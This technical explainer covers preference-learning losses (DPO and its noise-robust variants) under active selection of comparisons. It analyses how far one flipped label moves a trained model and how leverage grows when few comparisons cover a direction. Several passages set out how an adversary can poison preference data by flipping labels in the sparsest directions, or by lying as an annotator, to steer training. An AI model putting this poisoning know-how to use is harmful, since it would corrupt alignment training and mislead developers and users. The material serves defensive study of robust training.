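# Noise-robust preference losses as a limit on the influence of single labels under active selection

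## What are noise-robust preference losses, and why does active selection put them to the test?

A noise-robust preference loss is a formula for training a language model on human judgements when some of those judgements are wrong. Each judgement, or label, is an annotator's report of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. But annotators misread, get tired, disagree with one another and occasionally lie. The standard training formula treats every label as correct, while the robust versions allow for some error.

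Labels are also expensive, so a developer on a limited budget can let an algorithm choose which comparisons to send to annotators, usually those the model predicts with the least confidence. This is called active selection. Training then needs fewer labels to reach the same result, so each label has more influence, including any that are false. Researchers designed robust losses mostly for errors scattered at random through a large dataset. It is unclear whether they still help when the dataset is small and an algorithm has picked every item for its importance.

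### From a comparison to a push on the model

Most of the methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$, and that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two rewards are equal and an 88% chance when its reward is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so we can learn only the differences between rewards from comparisons.

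The older way to use such labels is to fit a separate reward model to them and then train the language model, by reinforcement learning, to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model and computes a reward from the language model itself. The calculation compares the probability that the model now gives a response with the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The logarithm of that ratio, times a positive constant $\beta$, is the response's implicit reward. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, taken in the direction of the label:

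$$z = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the response the annotator reported as better, $y_l$ the other response, and $\theta$ the parameters of the model being trained. The margin is positive when the implicit reward ranks the two responses as the label does, negative when it ranks them the opposite way, and zero when it scores them equally. Training starts from the reference model, so every margin is initially zero.

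DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$, averaged over all comparisons. At each training step, the strength of a comparison's effect on the parameters is proportional to $1-\sigma(z)$. This factor is near 0 when the model strongly agrees with the label, one half when the margin is zero, and near 1 when the model strongly disagrees. In plain DPO, the labels that look most like mistakes therefore have the strongest effect.

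Theory needs something simpler than a full language model, and most of it uses a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suggest removing a language model's last layer to obtain the features, so that $\theta$ is the weights of that layer alone. The normalising constants cancel when one response is compared with another, which leaves

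$$z = \beta\,(\theta^\top v - b),$$

where $v$ is the feature difference (features of the preferred response minus features of the other) and $b$ is the reference model's own log-probability gap between the two. This is logistic regression with an offset. A developer who trains all the layers changes the features along the way, so theorems about log-linear policies are a guide to real models and not a guarantee.

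Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The annotator prefers the second answer. Suppose that two features describe a response, one for accuracy and one for caution, and that the feature difference is $v=(0.6,\,0.2)$, with $\theta=(4,\,13)$, $b=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. These numbers are invented. Then $\theta^\top v=5$ and the margin is $0.1\times(5-1)=0.4$. The model gives the annotator's choice a 60% chance, the loss is 0.51, and the push has strength 0.40. If the label is reversed, the feature difference and the margin change sign, the loss rises to 0.91, and the comparison pushes the other way with strength 0.60.

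### How an algorithm chooses what to ask

The simplest selection rule is to query the comparison with the smallest margin in absolute value. The rule uses the absolute value because a margin has no meaningful sign until someone labels the comparison. Zhao and Jun (2026) reason in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that near-ties are the most ambiguous comparisons, so an answer to one is informative.

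A second rule ignores the margin's sign and size and looks at what earlier labels have left open. The parameter values that remain plausible form a confidence ellipsoid, long in the directions that few comparisons have tested and short in the others. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, query the comparison along whose feature difference the ellipsoid is widest. They measure the width as $\sqrt{v^\top H^{-1}v}$, with

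$$H=\sum_i \sigma(z_i)\,(1-\sigma(z_i))\,v_iv_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

The sum runs over the comparisons already labelled, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible.

D-optimal design, a much older idea from experimental statistics, selects a set of comparisons that together cover all directions well. It does this by maximizing the determinant of the information matrix, the sum in $H$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid volume. When an algorithm builds the set one comparison at a time, each addition multiplies the determinant of $H$ by $1+\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))\,v^\top H^{-1}v$. The greedy version therefore favours directions in which the ellipsoid is wide, with a mild preference for small margins. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise recommends training reward models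 on comparisons that differ in varied ways and whose outcomes are not nearly certain.

The rules can give different results. Suppose earlier labels have given 25 times as much information about the accuracy feature as about the caution feature, so that $H$ is diagonal with entries 25 and 1. Suppose also that, alongside the South African comparison, there is a second one in which the main difference is caution, with $v=(0.2,\,0.6)$ and a margin of 0.72.

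| Selection rule | South African comparison | Caution comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest absolute margin | 0.40 | 0.72 | South African |
| Widest ellipsoid | 0.23 | 0.60 | Caution |
| D-optimal (growth of determinant) | 1.3% | 8.0% | Caution |

Zhao and Jun object that selecting by width alone wastes labels, because if the whole plausible range for a margin lies above zero, the better response is already known, however wide the range. Their score subtracts the absolute margin from the width. They compare the two rules on an artificial problem with $d$ independent directions, all but one of them easy, and a margin of size $g$ in the hard one. The width rule needs on the order of $d/g^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d+1/g^2$. With 100 directions and a margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving comes from the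 99 easy directions, each of which then rests on very few labels.

Some selection rules favor comparisons where the model is confident of the preference. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, first pick the prompts on which the model's output varies most and then, among those, the comparisons with the largest absolute margins. They reason that a model can learn most where it is confident but wrong. They reported average win-rate gains of 1 to 6% on models of about a billion parameters. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tried the same two-stage rule on models of up to seven billion parameters. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection and produced almost no gain in win rate. They tested no other rule, so the practical value of active selection for language models is still an open question.

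The theoretical case is firmer. Das and colleagues construct a problem in which all prompts but one share the same feature difference, and the odd one points in a different direction. A learner who samples a small share of the prompts at random will almost surely miss the odd one and then get it wrong by a fixed amount of reward. The widest-ellipsoid rule sends the odd prompt to an annotator within the first few rounds. If the developer labels each prompt once, the odd prompt's label is the only evidence about its direction.

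### Why a label points the wrong way

A label can go against the majority without being a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.4, 40% of honest annotators choose the worse one. In the MultiPref dataset, two screened experts who judged the same pair of responses disagreed 50.1% of the time, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). Near-ties account for part of this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, declare ties most often when the chatbots rank nearly equal. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) set aside the examples on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, and still found opposed preferences in 24% of one dataset. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes reserving the word "noise" for lapses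 of attention and unclear instructions, and treating differences of belief as information worth recording. A training loss is computed from the label alone, so it treats an honest minority vote on a near-tie the same way as a false one.

Most of the theory covers random flips, in which every label is reversed with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, regardless of what the comparison contains. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows $\varepsilon$, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

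It is more realistic to let the flip rate vary across comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes it depend on the content of the comparison and on how the two responses relate. *PORT* (2026) tests its method under a constant flip rate of 40% and under flips whose probability depends on the gap in reward. If close comparisons are mislabeled more often and active selection favors them, the selected labels will contain more errors than a random sample, and an $\varepsilon$ estimated from a random sample will be too low.

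Chosen flips come from an adversary who picks which comparisons to corrupt, up to a flip budget $K$. Random flips at a rate of 1% reverse about ten labels in a thousand, wherever they fall. An adversary with $K=10$ reverses the same number but can place all ten in the sparsest directions. A guarantee about averages therefore gives no protection against chosen flips, which call for a bound on the worst set of $K$. However, chosen flips do not always do more harm than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) placed false labels where the reward model already favoured the wrong answer, so that a filter for surprising labels would miss them. Learners generally did worse than under random flips, but on one control task, Walker, they consistently did better. That adversary chose flips to evade the filter rather than to move the model as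 much as possible.

Adversaries can be divided into two kinds by when they act, and one kind corrupts a dataset after it is finished. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study this case in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and distinguish flipping labels from injecting data, which adds new comparisons. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the existing comparisons, but active selection weakens this restriction because the selector has already filled the dataset with comparisons that matter.

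The other kind of adversary acts during the learning loop. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) analyses a learner that chooses a pair of options in every round and receives one label. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. The literature calls this a strong adversary, while a weak one must decide without that information. A dishonest annotator in an active-selection pipeline is a strong adversary because the job involves seeing each query before answering it. An early lie can also change which queries come next. However, this annotator can't see future queries, whereas someone who corrupts a finished dataset can examine all of it before flipping any labels.

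### What the losses limit

The robust methods fall into five families. Label smoothing, which turns DPO into conservative DPO (cDPO), trains on a blend of the reported label and its reverse, weighted $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Unbiased correction, used in Chowdhury and colleagues' provably robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts a share of the reversed label's loss and rescales the remainder, so that the effects of random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ cancel on average. Losses that discount surprising labels shrink a label's gradient as the model disagrees with it more, and the redescending ones let the gradient fall toward zero. Gradient clipping caps the size of a label's gradient in any one training step. Trimming leaves out some comparisons. For example, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, drop the $K$ comparisons whose reversal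 would change the gradient most.

Except for trimming, these methods all adjust how strongly a label pushes the parameters at a given moment in training. The final parameters depend on how all the pushes balance. If hundreds of comparisons inform the same direction, they counter a false label's push almost at once. On the odd prompt in the construction by Das and colleagues, no other comparison counters it, so even a weak push can move the parameters a long way if training repeats it for enough steps. A label's influence is the distance that changing it moves the trained parameters, and its leverage is the part of that distance that comes from the scarcity of other comparisons in the same direction. A robust loss limits how hard a label pushes during training. Does it also limit the label's influence when a selector has placed the label where leverage is highest?

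## How far can one label move the model, and what does active selection change?

For a log-linear policy, we can calculate exactly how much reversing one label changes the total gradient, and closely approximate how far the trained parameters move as a result.

### The change in the gradient

For a comparison with feature difference $v$ and margin $z$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$g=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v.$$

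Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the comparison pushes them along $v$. Reversing the label changes the signs of $v$ and $z$. Since $1-\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$, the gradient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$, and the change is

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v+\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v=\beta v.$$

The result does not depend on the parameters $\theta$. Yang and colleagues proved this identity in their study of poisoning attacks. Their attacks rely on it because it lets an adversary calculate, before training begins, how every possible label flip would change the gradient.

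Flipping a label removes a true label and adds a false one. In the South African comparison, the original label had a strength of 0.40 and the reversed label 0.60. At a margin of 5 the strengths would be 0.007 and 0.993, which also total 1. When the model already agrees strongly with the true label, removing it changes little and nearly all the effect comes from adding the false one, whereas at a tie each accounts for half.

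In plain DPO, then, the margin doesn't affect how much a flipped label changes the gradient, so an adversary can get a larger change only by finding a pair with a longer $v$. Yang and colleagues assume, as most of the theory does, that no response has a feature vector longer than 1. No feature difference is then longer than 2, and no single flip changes the gradient by more than $2\beta$. Flipping several labels changes the summed gradient by $\beta$ times the sum of their feature differences.

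Yang and colleagues derive a similar identity for a separate reward model with linear rewards. If the developer trains all the layers of a language model with DPO, the algebra still works, but $v$ becomes the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. That difference changes as the parameters change, so an adversary can no longer calculate it once and reuse it.

### From the gradient to the parameters

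Suppose the developer minimises the summed loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$, that keeps the parameters near those of the reference model. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ all the pushes balance and the gradient is zero. After a flip, the gradient at the same point is $\beta v$, so training continues to a new balance at $\tilde\theta$. The curvature matrix

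$$C=\beta^2\sum_i \sigma(z_i)(1-\sigma(z_i))\,v_iv_i^\top+\lambda I$$

measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Setting $\beta v+C(\tilde\theta-\hat\theta)$ to zero gives

$$\tilde\theta-\hat\theta\approx-\beta\,C^{-1}v.$$

This is a first-order approximation because it uses the curvature at $\hat\theta$ throughout the parameters' move. Flipping the label doesn't itself change the curvature at any given $\theta$, because $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ and $vv^\top$ stay the same when $z$ and $v$ change sign.

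Statisticians have long used this kind of formula. *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models* (Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, 1989) defines an estimator's influence function as an inverse curvature matrix multiplied by one observation's contribution to the gradient. It approximates the effect of adding or deleting that observation. For a label flip, the contribution is the full $\beta v$, and the influence is the length of $\beta C^{-1}v$.

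Leverage comes from $C^{-1}$. The standard measure is

$$h=\beta^2\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))\,v^\top C^{-1}v,$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. It is close to 1 when the comparison supplies almost all the curvature in its own direction. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, adapted it from ordinary regression by weighting the observations, as Rodríguez explains. Without a penalty, the leverages of all the comparisons add up to the number of parameters $d$, so the average over $N$ comparisons is $d/N$.

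Flipping a comparison's label moves its own margin by about $\beta^2v^\top C^{-1}v$. When the penalty is negligible, $\beta$ cancels and this equals $v^\top H^{-1}v$, the square of the ellipsoid width that Das and colleagues use to choose queries. Their rule picks the comparison along which the ellipsoid is widest, so annotators receive the comparison whose label can move its own margin the most.

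The earlier example had $\beta=0.1$ and an information matrix $H$ with entries 25 for accuracy and 1 for caution. Reversing an annotator's label on the caution comparison lowers its margin by about 0.33, from 0.72. Reversing the label on the South African comparison lowers its margin by only 0.05, from 0.40. That comparison's feature difference is three times as large for accuracy as for caution, yet reversing its label lowers the caution weight by about 2.0 and the accuracy weight by only 0.24. Earlier labels constrain the accuracy weight tightly, so most of the error falls on caution, which few comparisons have tested.

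### A hundred labels in two directions

Let $\beta=1$, ignore the penalty, and suppose that every comparison is a near-tie whose feature difference is one of two perpendicular unit vectors. Each comparison adds curvature $\tfrac14$ in its own direction, so $n$ comparisons in one direction give curvature $n/4$, and flipping one of their labels moves the parameter by $4/n$ in that direction.

| Labels in first and second direction | Shift from one flip, first | Shift from one flip, second |
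|---|---|---|
| 95 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A shift of 0.8 lowers the model's probability for a response from 50% to 31%, while a shift of 0.04 lowers it only to 49%. The false label, the gradient change and the margin are the same in both cases. The shifts differ only because the leverage is 1/5 in the first direction and 1/95 in the second.

We can check the approximation exactly here. If $m$ of the $n$ labels in a direction favour one side, the best-fitting parameter is $\ln\frac{m}{n-m}$. With five labels split three to two, flipping one of the three moves the parameter from 0.41 to −0.41, a distance of 0.81. The approximation gave 0.80. But if the labels are split four to one, flipping the one opposing label makes them unanimous, and without a penalty the best-fitting parameter becomes infinite, while the first-order formula predicts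 a shift of only 1.25.

Labels are often unanimous in small datasets, and they are always unanimous when a direction has only one comparison, like the odd prompt in the construction by Das and colleagues. When the labels are unanimous, only the penalty or stopping training early limits the parameter. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, a single label puts the parameter at 1.63, and reversing the label moves it to −1.63, a distance of about 3.3. With $\lambda=0.01$, the distance grows to 6.7.

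Yang and colleagues also give a bound that needs no approximation. If the loss has curvature of at least $m$ in every direction and at every $\theta$, a change of $\beta v$ in the gradient moves the trained parameters by at most $\beta\lVert v\rVert/m$. This bound is loose. In the dataset with 95 and 5 labels, the weakest direction has a curvature of 1.25 at the tie, so the bound is at least 0.8 for every flip, even those that move the parameter by only 0.04. Because the logistic loss flattens at large margins, only the penalty guarantees a positive $m$ everywhere. In their later work on robust training, Yang and colleagues instead assume that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference model, where the curvature has a positive minimum.

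Because the loss flattens at large margins, near-ties hold the parameters most firmly for a given number of labels. A near-tie adds 0.25 to the curvature, while a comparison with a margin of 3 adds 0.045. Near-ties are therefore not dangerous in themselves, but the model's preference on them is easier to reverse. A shift of 0.08 reverses the preference if the margin is 0.05 and leaves it intact if the margin is 3.

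### Fewer labels, better spread

Active selection changes both of the factors that matter in the table, which are how many labels there are and how they are distributed. Suppose 5% of a large pool lies in the second direction. A developer who labels 100 random comparisons expects five there, but has a 12% chance of getting two or fewer. One flipped label would then move the parameter by 2 or more. An algorithm that selects 100 comparisons balanced between the two directions reduces the worst shift to 0.08. If the developer uses the algorithm to save money and labels only ten, the worst shift returns to 0.8.

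If the rarest of $d$ directions makes up a share $p$ of the pool, the worst shift is about $4/(pN)$ with $N$ random labels and $4d/n$ with $n$ balanced labels. The two are equal when $n=dpN$, which is ten in this example. A developer who collects more than ten balanced labels gets a smaller worst shift than random sampling would give, despite having fewer labels.

The average shift from flipping a label, however, is 0.08 in both datasets of 100 and 0.8 in the dataset of ten. The harm therefore depends on whether the number of false labels is fixed or grows with the dataset. An adversary who can flip only one label can move a parameter ten times as far in the smaller dataset. Random flips at a rate of 1% reverse one label in 100 on average, for an expected shift of 0.08. The expected shift is also 0.08 in the dataset of ten, but there it comes from a 10% chance of a shift of 0.8. An annotator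 who supplies a tenth of the labels and always lies in the same direction can move a parameter by roughly 0.8 in either balanced dataset.

How low can good selection push the worst case? Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, answered this for ordinary regression. Let a design $\xi$ give each candidate comparison $i$ a share $\xi_i$ of the labels, and let

$$M(\xi)=\sum_i\xi_i\,v_iv_i^\top,\qquad q(v)=v^\top M(\xi)^{-1}v.$$

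The quantity $q(v)$ is proportional to the variance of the prediction for $v$. Their theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The design maximises the determinant of $M(\xi)$, which makes it D-optimal.
2. The design minimises the largest value of $q$ among all candidates.
3. The largest value of $q$ equals $d$.

This is partly because the average of $q$, weighted by the shares, is $d$ for every design, so the maximum of $q$ can never be below $d$. With shares of 95% and 5%, $q$ is 1.05 in the first direction and 20 in the second, and the weighted average is 2. With an even split, $q$ is 2 in both directions. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that an optimal design confined to $d$ points always weights them equally, so the best split here is 50% each.

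For near-ties with $\beta=1$ and no penalty, flipping a label moves that comparison's margin by $4q(v)/N$, and a D-optimal design reduces the worst case to $4d/N$. No selection rule can do better, even with comparisons that aren't near-ties, because the average leverage is fixed at $d/N$ and no comparison adds more than a quarter of its $vv^\top$ to the curvature. For a last layer with 4,000 features, the smallest possible worst case is 0.16 with 100,000 labels and 1.6 with 10,000. The first-order formula isn't accurate for a shift as large as 1.6, but the result indicates that single labels matter a great deal when there are only 10,000.

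The theorem also applies to preferences, with some changes. In logistic models, the information in a comparison depends on its margin, so *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) states the equivalence for given parameter values, which a developer doesn't know in advance. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the theorem from single vectors to lists of responses that annotators rank. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses the theorem to analyse optimal designs for preference data.

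Other selection rules don't aim for balance. Zhao and Jun's artificial problem has 100 directions, one of them hard, with a margin of 0.1. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the width rule collects about 100 labels in every direction. Zhao and Jun's rule collects about 100 in the hard direction and one in each of the others, which is efficient because an easy preference needs little evidence if annotators are honest. In the hard direction, a flip moves the margin by 0.04 under either rule, so an adversary needs three flips to reverse the preference. In each of the 99 easy directions, an adversary needs only one flip under Zhao and Jun's rule.

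All these figures are for a fixed set of comparisons, but in a live loop a false label also affects which comparisons the algorithm selects next.

### Capping the residual and capping the position

The same problem arose in robust statistics decades ago. In ordinary regression, an observation contributes its residual $r$ (the gap between the observed and the predicted value) multiplied by its position, the vector $x$ of explanatory variables. Huber's estimator, the best-known robust method, caps the residual by replacing $r\,x$ with $\psi(r)\,x$, where $\psi$ leaves small residuals unchanged and holds larger ones at a fixed limit. It doesn't cap the position, so an observation far from the others can still pull the fit towards itself. The fit may then pass so close to that observation that its residual never reaches the cap.

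*Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation* (Welsch, 1980) shows this with house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. One tract, in Charlestown, had ten times the average leverage, but its residual was not among the largest. Under least squares, deleting the tract changed its own predicted price by 1.66 standard errors. Huber's estimator cut the number of highly influential tracts from 23 to 5, but this tract still had an influence of 1.20. When Welsch instead weighted each tract based on the product of its leverage and residual, the Charlestown tract's influence fell to 0.13. The crime coefficient was −0.012 under least squares and −0.011 under Huber's estimator, but deleting five influential tracts changed it to −0.019.

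Estimators that limit the whole product are called bounded-influence estimators. *A bounded influence regression estimator* (Chave and Thomson, 2003) describes two older forms. Mallows's form multiplies the capped residual $\psi(r)$ by a weight $w(x)$ that shrinks as leverage grows, so the contribution is $w(x)\,\psi(r)\,x$. Schweppe's form also divides the residual by the weight before capping it, which gives $w(x)\,\psi(r/w(x))\,x$. Suppose the cap is 1 and an observation's weight is 0.25. If its residual is 1, both forms reduce it to 0.25. If its residual is 0.2, Mallows's form reduces it to 0.05, while Schweppe's leaves it at 0.2. Schweppe's form wastes less good data, but it can converge to the wrong answer when errors are asymmetric.

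Krasker and Welsch (1982), in *Efficient Bounded-Influence Regression Estimation*, looked for the most precise Schweppe-type estimator under a chosen limit on influence. They measured an observation's influence on each combination of parameters in units of that combination's standard error, and limited the largest value. Künsch and colleagues point out that this limit can't be lower than $\sqrt d$. The average squared influence is $d$, so the largest squared influence is at least $d$. The same argument is behind the theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz.

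In logistic regression, the residual is the label, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) confirms that, even for the standard fit, influence is bounded in the label but unbounded in the position. For this reason Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert (1985), in *Optimally Bounded Score Functions for Generalized Linear Models*, could bound influence with a weight that does not depend on the label. They call this method pessimistic because it downweights observations for their potential effect on the fit, and most high-leverage observations do no harm.

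Künsch and colleagues capped the product of residual and leverage instead, and added a correction that keeps the average contribution at zero when the labels are honest. Suppose the model gives response A a 90% chance. A label for A has a residual of 0.1 and a label for B has one of −0.9, which average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. If the estimator caps residuals at 0.3, the average becomes 0.06, and honest labels push the model too far towards A. The correction subtracts 0.067 from each residual before capping, which leaves contributions of 0.033 and −0.3, each a third of its original size.

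With only two outcomes, the corrected method always reduces to a weight that ignores the label, like that of Stefanski and colleagues. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the contributions of the two labels, and let $p$ be the probability of A. If $p\,u_A+(1-p)\,u_B=0$, then $u_A=s(1-p)$ and $u_B=-s\,p$ for some $s$, so both labels get the same weight $s$. A loss that discounts surprising labels more than expected ones must therefore accept some bias on the individual comparison, even when annotators are honest. This bias can be worth accepting. On a small medical dataset with two badly fitting observations, Künsch and colleagues found that omitting the correction reduced the weights of those observations to about 0.4, whereas the corrected version with the same cap left them above 0.8.

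Their other example uses data on whether 150 elderly Americans took part in the food stamp programme. One person with a very low income did not, and deleting that person changed the income coefficient by 0.73 in the standard fit and by 0.26 in the robust one. The robust change is still large because only 24 people took part, six of them in one of the categories the model uses. Künsch and colleagues estimate that the effective sample size is between 17 and 150, and conclude that any reasonable estimator has to make some use of the outliers.

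A dataset built by active selection has this character by design, which makes position weights less effective than they were in Boston. The Charlestown tract shared its crime coefficient with 505 others, so when its weight was reduced, the others determined the coefficient. In the second direction of the 95-and-5 dataset, all five comparisons have the same leverage and receive the same weight $w$. The flip then changes the gradient by $w$ and the curvature falls to $5w/4$, so the shift is still 0.8. The weight only helps if something else also constrains the parameter. With a penalty of $\lambda=1$, the shift is 0.44 at full weight and 0.16 at a weight of 0.2. However, the four unflipped labels in that direction also count for less. Uncertainty weighting, a more recent related method, has the same trade-off.

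*Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) bounds the largest possible influence in a robust logistic regression that caps both the residual and the weighted position. The influence is at most twice the product of the two caps, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. Log-linear DPO already satisfies both caps, since residuals are below 1 and feature differences have length at most 2. The bound therefore depends on the curvature in the weakest direction, which is determined by the comparisons that the selector chose.

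How far one flipped label moves the trained parameters depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the label's gradient. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) derives influence functions for DPO and several robust variants, but compares only the gradient, the part that depends on the flipped label. Each loss also has its own curvature. Halving the DPO loss, for example, halves both the gradient from every label and the curvature, so without a penalty one flip moves the trained parameters exactly as far as before.

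## Do label smoothing and provably robust DPO reduce the effect of a flipped label?

Label smoothing (cDPO) and unbiased correction (rDPO) combine the same two quantities: the DPO loss on the reported label, $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, and the DPO loss on its reverse, $\ell(-z)$. Under either method a comparison contributes

$$L(z)=a\,\ell(z)+b\,\ell(-z),$$

and only the weights differ.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $a-b$ | $a+b$ |
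|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| cDPO | $1-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $1-2\varepsilon$ | $1$ |
| rDPO | $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | $\frac{-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | $1$ |

Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO a year later because cDPO's average loss under random flips differs from the loss on clean labels.

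### One family, two multipliers

The gradient of $L$ is $-\beta\,[a(1-\sigma(z))-b\,\sigma(z)]\,v$. Reversing the label changes the signs of $v$ and $z$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\,[a\,\sigma(z)-b(1-\sigma(z))]\,v$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\beta\,(a-b)\,v.$$

Under plain DPO, flipping a label changed the gradient by $\beta v$, so each method multiplies that change by $a-b$. As before, the change does not depend on the margin.

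The functions $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ have the same second derivative, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so a comparison's curvature is $a+b$ times its value under DPO. Since $a+b=1$ for both methods, neither changes the curvature. At any given parameters, cDPO therefore multiplies a flip's first-order influence by $1-2\varepsilon$, and rDPO multiplies it by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ these factors are 0.4 and 2.5, so rDPO gives each label more influence than DPO does, even though it is provably robust to random noise.

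rDPO's correction depends on this amplification. At a tie with $\varepsilon=0.1$, every label pushes with strength 0.5 under DPO. If annotators reverse one label in ten, the average push towards the truth is $0.9\times0.5-0.1\times0.5=0.4$, because the false labels cancel part of the true ones. Under rDPO every label pushes with strength 0.625, so the average is $0.9\times0.625-0.1\times0.625=0.5$, the same as DPO without errors. Under cDPO every label pushes with strength 0.4 and the average falls to 0.32. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a flipped label pushes rDPO harder in the wrong direction than it pushes DPO or cDPO. The correction relies on true labels being in the majority.

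Without a penalty, rescaling the rDPO loss doesn't remove the amplification, because it changes the gradient and the curvature by the same factor. Influence depends on the ratio $(a-b)/(a+b)$.

Under DPO, the weight on a label's gradient approaches 1 as the model's disagreement with the label grows. Fujisawa and colleagues show that label smoothing (cDPO) lowers this limit and provably robust DPO (rDPO) raises it, but neither reduces it to zero, so labels that look wrong still affect training. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 0.9 for cDPO and 1.125 for rDPO.

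### Ten labels on one comparison

Suppose ten annotators label the same comparison and a share $q$ of them prefer response A. Without a penalty, the model's fitted probability for A is

$$p=b+(a-b)\,q,$$

provided this lies between 0 and 1, and the fitted margin is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the margins in favour of A are as follows.

| Labels for A | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
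| 10 | no limit | 2.20 | no limit |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | no limit |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.51 |

When the share for A falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the margin falls by 0.98 under DPO, 0.72 under cDPO and 1.44 under rDPO. The cDPO and rDPO falls differ from the DPO fall by somewhat more than the factors of 0.8 and 1.25 suggest, because cDPO settles at smaller margins, where the logistic loss curves more, and rDPO at larger ones, where it curves less. The factors are accurate close to a tie.

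All three columns change sign at $q=1/2$, because $a+b=1$ makes the fitted probability one half exactly when $q$ is one half. An adversary facing eight labels for A and two for B needs three flips to produce a tie and a fourth to reverse the preference, whichever loss the developer uses. Smoothing reduces the effect of each flipped label, but it reduces the effect of each honest label by the same factor, so their relative weight does not change.

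The result extends to comparisons that share features, as long as all the margins are small. The sigmoid is then almost a straight line, so the three methods' fitted parameters differ only by the factor $(a-b)/(a+b)$, and every fitted margin keeps its sign. For near-ties, using cDPO at $\varepsilon=0.1$ has about the same effect as raising DPO's $\beta$ by a quarter, which also keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

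Plain DPO can tolerate a lot of random noise without any correction, because a majority of honest labels already fixes the sign. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves this for a family of losses that includes DPO, after a limited number of training steps. If the preferred and rejected examples are well separated and there are enough of them, the share of new comparisons the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is just below one half. With poorly separated data, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Im and Li expect a weaker guarantee for a fixed number of corrupted labels in the worst arrangement, but they do not derive one.

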